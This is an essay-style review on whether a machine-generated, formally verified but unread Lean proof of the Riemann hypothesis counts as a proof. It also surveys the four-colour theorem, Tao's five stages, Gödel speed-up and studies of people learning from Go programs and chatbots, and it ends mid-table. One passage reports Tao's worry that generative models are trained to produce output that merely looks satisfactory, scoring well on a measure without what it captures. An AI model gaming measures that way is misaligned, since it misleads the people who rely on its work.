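Mathematicians agree that the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks, but they disagree about whether to call it a proof. Cutts (2026) recalls in *AI is turning math into a science* that, a year before the code's release, Jordan Ellenberg had said he wouldn't consider a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis a real proof or care that it existed. The argument goes back to 1976, when two mathematicians proved the four color theorem using a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. An unread proof seems to add to human knowledge, because people can rely on the theorem and derive others from it. But they can't learn from an unread proof why the theorem holds, and mathematicians disagree about how much that matters.

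### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. This is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by contradiction. The proof assumes that some maps need five colours and considers one with as few regions as possible, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. If this map has a region with only three neighbours, one can merge that region into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the region in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, so it can't contain such a region.

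Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them, and that it couldn't contain any, for reasons like the one above. They proved the first claim mostly by hand, but the second took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what a proof is. His argument has four steps:

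1. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and see that each step follows.
2. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. People accept that part because they trust the machine and its program, and their grounds for this trust are empirical, like an astronomer's grounds for trusting a telescope.
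4. So either nobody has proved the theorem, or a proof no longer has to be surveyable and mathematics now rests partly on experiment.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem and chose the second option. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose colleagues come to trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. He then asked how appealing to a computer is different.

The idea of surveyability comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that Wittgenstein meant people must be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, even if it is long or difficult.

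Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied to Tymoczko that surveyability lets people check a proof but isn't what makes it a proof. If so, any other reliable way of checking will do. Georges Gonthier strengthened this reply in 2005 by checking the whole four-colour proof with a proof assistant, so people no longer have to trust a long program written for one theorem. This also answers the question about Simon, because nobody could inspect his mind, but anyone can read the small program that checks a Lean proof, or write a rival one.

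Surveyability is also a poor guide to understanding. Cutts estimates that reading the original 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. At the same pace, the compact edition's 76,000 lines would take about 16 working days. Following the code would take much longer, but a determined number theorist could get through it and might still not know why the hypothesis is true.

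Mathematicians learned something from the four-colour proof. To show that their list was complete, Appel and Haken used a technique called discharging, which gives each region a number, moves parts of these numbers between neighbours, and shows that a map with none of the listed arrangements would give the wrong total. Graph theorists have since used it on many other colouring problems. But people worked out that part of the proof themselves, and the computer's part has taught them very little. After 50 years, nobody has found a proof that does without the computer's part.

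### Thurston's measure of progress

In a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston attributed the four-colour controversy to people's desire to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He measured the success of mathematicians by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

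His best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although there was plenty left to do. Thurston thought this was partly because he had written up his results in a form few people could learn from and had left newcomers little reason to join. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and that field grew. (The geometry in the knot theorem comes from this later work.) This is only one case, told by the person at its centre, but it suggests that even correct human proofs can drive mathematicians out of a field if they arrive faster than others can absorb them.

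Yehuda Rav made a related point in 1999 with an imaginary machine called PYTHIAGORA, which Enayat describes. A mathematician types in any statement and the machine replies "true" or "false". With such a machine, people who only wanted to know which statements are true could stop proving things. Rav thought they would then lose most of what proofs give them, such as methods, constructions and links between problems. This would explain why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they have already proved.

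Rav may have underestimated how much a bare answer can help, since the information that the sum-product conjecture was false helped GPT-5.5 Pro. But that answer was useful mainly as a hint for finding the argument, which supports Rav's main point.

Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem is a good example of a valuable but incorrect proof. It contained a mistake that nobody found for 11 years, but its method of swapping two colours along a chain of regions was sound. The method soon led to a proof that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken still relied on it a century later.

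### Tao's argument and the five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses similar ideas to explain what AI changes. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, understand the world, train students, sustain a community and create beautiful work. In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people then studied and which eventually reached students through textbooks.

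Because the goals advanced together, solving problems was a proxy for the others, and mathematicians could achieve most of them by rewarding whoever solved a problem first. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a machine can solve problems in ways that nobody learns from, the number of solved problems can rise without any progress on the other goals.

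Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Developers train generative models to produce output that looks satisfactory, so the output tends to score well on a measure even when it lacks what the measure is supposed to capture. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to advertise, and a solution to a famous problem is easier to advertise than a better textbook.

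He then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. He starts with "solve as many unsolved problems as possible", which would reward wrong proofs. Adding a requirement to verify the proofs still allows correct proofs that nobody understands, so he adds clear writing, and so on. He ends up with five stages:

| Stage | What it produces | What piles up if the next stage is too slow |
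| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | A proposed proof | Proofs nobody has checked |
| Verification | A proof known to be correct | Correct proofs nobody can follow |
| Exposition | A readable account | Papers waiting for referees |
| Publication | A result other mathematicians have examined and accepted | Published results that remain outside the standard theory |
| Canonicalization | The best proof, in its natural generality, in the textbooks | – |

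Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines produce 100 verified proofs a month and mathematicians can work five of them into the standard theory. If the machines double their output, mathematicians can still work in only five, and the number left over each month rises from 95 to 195. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being the first to prove a theorem and more to explaining, refereeing and organising. He also proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain should count as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". The Riemann proof is incomplete by that rule, because Alpöge can't yet explain it.

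The evidence is mixed on whether solving problems has become separated from the other goals. Mathematicians soon learned from the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample, and only the Riemann proof clearly fits Tao's fear. The first two results were short, so an argument's length may matter more than whether a machine produced it. The foliations story also suggests that the goals were never quite as closely linked as Tao implies.

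### Texts that are too smooth to learn from

Tao expects AI systems to get better at exposition, but he thinks they could overdo it. In a paper by a person, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces, which Tao calls "natural friction", show readers where to slow down. A model can polish a proof until the difficult steps look as simple as the routine ones, and the proof is then hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

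Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, on which he wrote frustrated notes when he was much younger. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. This is weak evidence because Tao went on to win a Fields Medal, and other readers presumably gave up on Bourgain and learned nothing. But the explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving one group a proof with the signs of difficulty and another group the same proof without them. A writer could also ask a model to mark the hard steps, though it may be bad at predicting which steps a person will find hard.

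Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that reading even a good explanation is enough to understand an argument. He believes people come to understand it by writing it themselves. He compares a mathematician who passes on a model's explanation to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, without knowing how to play. He is referring to Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample, for which Tao used a chatbot.

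The comparison is unfair to Tao. The novice would be helpless in a third game, whereas Tao understood the argument well enough to identify the step that still needed a better explanation. The objection is stronger against people who have a model write hundreds of pages and don't work through them. Weinreich suggests that journals should recognise as a "co-owner" of a result anyone who can show that they understand it as well as an author would. In practice this would be close to Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk, although Weinreich, unlike Tao, opposes any use of AI in mathematics.

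### De Toffoli and Duede's definition

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to change the definition of a proof. They argue that a proof traditionally gave mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they could, at least in principle, check it themselves. So a proof had to be intelligible and shareable.

Ordinary proofs are very reliable even though they contain gaps and small mistakes, and philosophers had to explain why. The standard explanation is that a good proof could always be expanded into a formal one, with every step written out, so formal proofs came to look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs shows that this ideal leaves out something important, because code can be formally correct even if nobody can understand it. They define a proof as something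 that people can share and understand and that, above all, gives them insight, so the Riemann code does not count as one.

Their point about taking someone's word is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who runs a checker on the Riemann code doesn't have to believe Alpöge, though the result still depends on the software and the computer. Mathematicians also take each other's word all the time, as Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody once understood each part of that proof, and nobody can say this of the Riemann code. This difference is probably the best reason to treat the two cases differently.

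Requiring insight also has awkward consequences. Many published proofs are long calculations that teach experts almost nothing, but nobody says their theorems are unproved. People also gain insight gradually and at different times, so the Riemann hypothesis might count as proved for a specialist in automorphic forms years before it did for anyone else. Tao's word "incomplete" avoids these problems, because one can use it to accept that a theorem is true and still say that mathematicians have work to do.

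*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives more practical reasons to want an intelligible proof. First, a misplaced sign can ruin a calculation, but someone can usually repair the mistake if the overall strategy is clear. Formal checking mostly removes this reason, since it catches the mistake. Second, a clear strategy helps people judge whether an argument will also work in other settings, and formal checking doesn't help with that.

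### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics. But they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because they see solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complain that companies rush out solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. They also fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Weinreich reports that about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by late September.

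The fear that machine proofs will drive mathematicians away from fertile fields is a prediction. Thurston's experience with foliations supports it, but the unit distance proof seems to have drawn people in, since several groups of mathematicians took up the idea behind it. A few months is also too short to tell whether a field is emptying.

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects to making understanding the one primary goal. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding and solve problems to gain it. Gowers thinks having both kinds has been good for mathematics.

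Gowers agrees that people learn from working on problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next ones are 6 and 6. He found that the differences eventually become constant for any power n, and that the constant is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he studied the topic later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. If a machine had given him a proof, he might never have played with the differences.

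Levent Doğan, the other contributor to *Two responses*, also thinks understanding matters, but says mathematicians share the blame. Universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for producing papers, so Doğan finds it strange to complain when machines become very good at producing them. Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems the residue of mathematical work, and thinks AI has only exposed an old habit of mistaking them for the product. András Juhász, who worked on the knot theorem, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

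### Building on theorems that nobody understands

Nguyen defends unread proofs by arguing that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so a verified machine proof gives them one more tool. He also calls understanding a luxury in some sense, since people already live with many natural phenomena they don't fully understand.

A test for prime numbers illustrates the first point. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a way to test a number n using smaller numbers called bases. A prime passes the test for every base. Eric Bach later showed that if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions as well as for zeta, then every odd composite number fails for at least one base below

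2(ln n)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of 100 digits, this means trying at most about 106,000 bases. Until November 2026, a number that passed them all was certainly prime only if the hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude's release covers Dirichlet L-functions, so the condition is gone, and nobody had to read the code to remove it.

The practical gain is small, because mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime. But many other theorems begin with the same assumption. A person can understand why Bach's bound follows from the hypothesis without knowing why the hypothesis is true. In such cases an unread proof adds a little to understanding too, because people then know that their explanation does not rest on a false assumption.

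Nguyen's comparison with navigation is less convincing. He points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody misses it now that satellites do the job. But engineers understand satellite navigation and can repair or improve it. If nobody understands a proof, people can use the theorem as stated, but they can't tell which assumptions they could weaken unless they ask the machine again.

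Others defend machine proofs as raw material. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) find the growth of mathematical knowledge extremely exciting and expect mathematicians to interpret what AI systems discover. They don't dispute the medallists' main principle, since they say the aim is to expand human knowledge and understanding, not only to produce more theorems. In a shorter version with the same title, they recommend pairing Lean verification with exposition that people can read. They also argue that people will remain contributors because any library of results is finite while mathematics is infinite. That doesn't follow, because although there will always be unproved theorems, people may be unable to find many worthwhile ones before a machine does.

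A better argument is that mathematicians often value a proof for the concepts in it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a preprint that contained his brightest mathematical idea and that he never published. He says its real innovation was a couple of definitions rather than the theorem they helped to prove, and those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. If that is typical, people can search a machine's proof for useful definitions and discard most of the rest. Alpöge has treated his own proof in roughly this way. According to Landymore, he thought he couldn't produce anything readable, so he released the code and left much of the simplifying to others. They have removed nearly all of the code, but nobody has yet reported a new concept that number theorists can use elsewhere.

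### How much of the dispute is about a word

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which requires only that each statement be an axiom or follow from earlier ones. Lean applies a standard close to this. The Riemann code, written out in full, is a proof by Hilbert's definition whether or not anyone reads it, but not by De Toffoli and Duede's.

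The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether people disagree only about a word by banning the word and seeing what they still disagree about. Without the word "proof", both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that several programs have checked a derivation of it, and that nobody can explain the hardest part. So the argument over whether the derivation is a proof is largely about the word.

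The question still has practical consequences, because journals, prize committees and universities have to apply some definition. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, would separate the two jobs that a published proof now does. Publications would mainly help people understand mathematics, and a "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure progress. Heidari and Mohseni's labels, "verified" and "understood", would do something similar without a new system.

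Several disagreements remain after the word is gone, and evidence could settle them:

- whether a flood of solved problems drives people out of a field or attracts them;
- whether people can learn as much from reading a machine's explanation as from writing their own;
- whether models will learn to explain new ideas as well as they explain old ones.

Gowers and the medallists disagree about how much a solution is worth by itself. They could still disagree even if they agreed on all these facts.

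### Short theorems without short proofs

All these views assume that someone could explain the theorem eventually. Mathematical logic gives some reason to doubt that this is always possible. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a result, now called his speed-up theorem, about how long proofs have to be. One can illustrate it with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and this sentence:

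G: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Gödel had already shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves in the language of arithmetic. Let G be the sentence "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic below a certain length." If G had a proof that short, G would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a false statement. As long as the axioms are sound, there is no such proof, so G is true.

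Peano arithmetic can also prove G, by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of G. But since G is true, any such proof needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the argument in the previous paragraph into a formal proof short enough to write down.

Gödel's theorem is much more general. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length l in the stronger system but no proof of length f(l) or less in the weaker one. Adding axioms doesn't end the problem, because the stronger system also has theorems whose shortest proofs are very long.

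A related argument shows that some short theorems in systems like Peano arithmetic have only very long proofs. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. The computer could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for systems like Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate such a limit.

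These results don't show that such theorems are impossible to teach. G has no usable proof in Peano arithmetic, but a paragraph is enough to show a reader why it is true. The logician Harvey Friedman found less artificial examples, including the theorem that a certain kind of sequence of branching diagrams must end. Any proof of this theorem that avoids certain strong axioms is too long to write down, but with those axioms the proof takes a few pages.

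New concepts can shorten proofs even without new axioms. Logicians have shown that some proofs become longer by a tower of exponentials if they can't use lemmas, which let a proof establish a general fact once and then reuse it. This partly supports the raw-material view, because a proof that looks hopeless may only lack the right intermediate ideas. It also means that a long machine proof is poor evidence that no short one exists. The four-colour theorem may have no short proof, since people have looked for one for decades without success, but nobody has shown this.

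Some true statements almost certainly have no manageable proof from any axioms that people now accept. Nobody knows whether mathematicians would care about many of them. If a machine proved an important one with a trillion-step proof that nobody could shorten, people could know it was true and use it, but they couldn't learn the proof.

### Whether human minds have fixed limits

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", and he bases part of his case on the theory of computation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

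1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any mind.
3. A person with pen and paper can also carry out any program, and can use machines to add speed and memory.
4. So other minds can be faster than ours or remember more, but they can't have a kind of understanding that is closed to us.

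Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a program to understanding what it does. A patient person could calculate AlphaZero's moves by hand, given millions of years, and still not understand why the queen retreats. John Searle made a similar objection in 1980, with a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Deutsch thinks people understand things by creating explanations and criticising them, and he doesn't claim that following rules is the same as understanding. If so, the theory of computation alone doesn't show that people can create every explanation, and his conclusion remains a conjecture.

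Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn take the opposite view, that some things may be beyond human understanding. A rat can learn many mazes, but apparently not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky sees no reason to think that human beings, who are also animals, are free of such limits. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Enayat wonders whether mathematicians could end up like the scholars in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, who study an alien ocean for decades and largely fail to understand it.

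Deutsch's defenders can point out that people, unlike rats, have language, writing and mathematics, which let them extend their concepts on purpose. Convincing examples of something permanently beyond human understanding are also hard to find. Even the Jacobian counterexample turned out to have an explanation people could follow. But people can report only what they managed to understand, so their record of success doesn't show that there are no limits.

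People learning from machines may run out of time or memory before they reach anything that humans cannot understand in principle. They can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, and they have only a few decades to study. An explanation that takes 300 years to learn would be within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but no student could finish it. A community might still divide it up, as group theorists did with the classification of finite simple groups. Each part would then have someone who understood it, and everyone would have to trust the others for the rest.

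## Experiments on whether people learn from machines

Once professional Go players could study with programs stronger than any person, they made better moves in tournaments where no program could help them. Experiments with ordinary learners have had more mixed results. A machine's explanation can help people, make no difference or leave them worse off, and students who practise with a chatbot may do better while they have it but worse in the exam. The important measure in all these studies is unaided performance, or how well people do when they no longer have the machine.

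### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the grid than the other. The program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by the end of 2017 anyone could download a superhuman program.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman program:

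quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's own choice would win 54 per cent of the time and the player's move 51 per cent, the player's move scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made it differ from every earlier game in the database, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

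Average quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose clearly. Novelty had been gradually falling, as one would expect when earlier games accumulate, but it jumped at about the same time.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) reports a fairly large gain, based on 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the programs came out, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, or roughly 30 per cent. Young players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than the strongest. Players may not use programs in professional matches, so they must have learned something.

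Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play partly by encouraging people to try new moves, but their figures give this little support. Before AI programs were available, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and first new moves by about 1.11, nearly closing the gap. But each game has only one first new move, so these moves can directly account for very little of the overall improvement. Players apparently learned to judge better when to try a new move, but this need not have caused the improvement in their other moves.

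### Whether the programs caused the improvement

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, so *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the armed forces, and Go players on military service had little chance to use the new programs. Across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, players with access improved significantly after October 2017, while those in the military did not.

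Soldiers also played at most one tournament a month and presumably trained less, so access to AI was not the only difference between the groups. But that was just as true before 2017, when neither group was improving, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap opened when it did.

AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had almost no effect on the quality of human play. People could see its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. Play improved after the release of Leela Zero, an open program, in October 2017. Leela Zero displayed candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. However, players still had to work out the reasons from these numbers and sequences of moves. Leela Zero also let them try any position as often as they liked and get immediate feedback, and this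 unlimited practice could explain the improvement equally well.

Chess players did not get the same boost. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that quality had improved steadily over four decades. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, at least by 2021. This is probably because chess players had been studying with engines stronger than themselves since about 2000, whereas Go players got their first superhuman program in 2016 or 2017. A field may therefore see an improvement like the one in Go only once.

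### Principles or memorised openings

Go players might have improved just by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- *Moves that differ from KataGo's choice.* About 60 per cent of moves do, and these improved too.
- *Later moves.* By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
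- *Replies to a surprise.* Players also improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

They also added 600,000 moves to the database from games that a program played against itself, and dated those moves just before AlphaGo. If players had been copying novel moves from programs, the copied moves would no longer have counted as new, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

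These tests make it unlikely that players memorised whole sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out memory of smaller patterns or individual moves. Go players learn standard corner patterns, called joseki, so a position can be new as a whole even though the player knows the pattern in each corner by heart. A player may also remember the program's second choice, or its answer to a common mistake.

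In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied these corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves in one corner. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, but it soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. The top tenth of players adopted the new pattern more than the bottom tenth. Players also spent less time on these corner patterns and more on later moves, as if they had prepared the patterns at home. So professionals did memorise a good deal.

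*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed just the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest and brief disruption. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but players still start in much the same places, and AI has mainly changed how they continue.

Memorised patterns probably don't explain the whole improvement. In the Korean data, it extended over each player's first 50 moves, roughly the first 100 moves of a game. An eight-move pattern in each of the four corners would account for only 32 of those. Some patterns are longer, but they are unlikely to fill 100 moves. The players therefore seem to have gained some judgement about the early middle of the game. They showed no improvement in later moves, where positions vary too much to prepare for.

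*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in style across the first 200 moves. The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded which predictions shifted together. They repeated this to build a network of groups and contested areas whose outcomes are linked. They measured the network's "tension" by the largest eigenvalue of its table of links, which is high when one move can affect many fights at once. Professionals now keep more fights unresolved than they did before 2016, and their games are more like those of strong programs.

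The paper's title is stronger than its data support. Tension was stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the weaker Go programs of the time, but the spread of online play could also have caused it. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since random moves produce even more of it. Professionals did change how they play the middle of the game, on decent evidence, but the study is poor evidence that they learned this from a machine.

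### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Go programs don't explain their moves in words, but in 2018 Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested a program that produces readable rules. Their trial was the first to meet Michie's ultra-strong standard. The program's rule was relational, meaning it described how things are connected, as in "a grandparent is a parent of a parent". Participants could not work out the rule from examples alone, but those who received the program's version could apply it correctly to new cases.

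In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked whether such rules always help. They disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game" so that people could not use what they already knew. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. In these rules, a "pair" is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

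| Position | The program's rule, in words | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | None |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two moves | Scores fell after the lesson (p = 0.005) |

The researchers recruited 90 people online and randomly divided 58 with middling initial scores into two groups of 29. Both groups took a 15-question test, studied nine positions with the right answers, and took a similar test afterwards. One group also saw the program's rules, explained in words and pictures.

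The evidence for the positive result is weak. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and a second Island Game sample had usable data from only nine students. Because the trial compared three kinds of position, a cautious statistician would want a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. The trial is therefore better evidence that an explanation can confuse people than that it can teach them.

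To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first concerns how complex a rule people can take in. The program writes each rule as a set of clauses, which are short if-then statements. If there are m templates for a clause, p basic terms and at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible programs with n clauses is about

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

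In the Island Game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle two clauses and the students four. People given a longer rule than they can handle may remember only part of it, and then do worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

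The second limit is that using the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The researchers estimate effort by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of. The one-move rule only tells people to look for a winning move, which they would do anyway, so it doesn't help.

The researchers estimated the first limit from the same trial it is supposed to explain, so the trial can't confirm it. The general idea is still plausible, and the window may be wider if teachers divide a rule into parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues found that people learned better when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some participants rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies, which solve a problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

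In the 2025 trial in which language models' explanations proved no better than self-study, participants had to learn to choose the test that best divides the remaining possibilities. If a circuit has eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54. Participants learned this on electrical circuits and then also had to apply it to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

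Short explanations by human experts helped participants who had started with higher scores. The models' explanations didn't, although other language models had rated them above the hand-made templates that worked in earlier trials. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations were too complex for the task. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would be poor evidence of that. Such a rating would also be poor evidence that the model-written guides to the Riemann proof explain it well.

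### Whether a machine's strategy survives

A lesson that one person learns can still disappear if nobody passes it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online. Participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added to or subtracted from their score. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, which could bring the total to 2,650 (7 × 400 − 150).

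The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They copied that player's moves, tried the same network alone and then solved new networks. The next generation could learn from those last solutions.

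Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines. In nine of these, at least some players in every later generation still used it, but the other six lost it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in the later generations of the populations that began with machines described the strategy in writing, so they were not just copying moves. These populations' advantage over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last, which suggests that some knowledge was being lost.

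Brinkmann and colleagues identify three conditions for a machine's discovery to last:

- People rarely find it themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
- They can see that it works better.

The experimenters had to design the task to meet all three conditions. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without a machine, and they couldn't learn strategies that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. The final task also had a score that made the best teacher obvious, and 87 per cent of learners chose the player with the highest score. Scientists seldom have such a score, and in simulations good strategies tended to disappear when agents could not tell who was doing well. The Riemann proof meets the first condition, but its hardest part has so far not met the second.

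### Tutors, chatbots and exams

Most people who learn from AI today use a chatbot to study something others already know. In *AI to Learn 2.0*, Shintani (2026) distinguishes what people achieve with a machine's help from what they can explain or do afterwards. One can improve while the other gets worse.

In a study published in PNAS in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld answers, and some had only their notes and textbooks. All then took an exam without AI.

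| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

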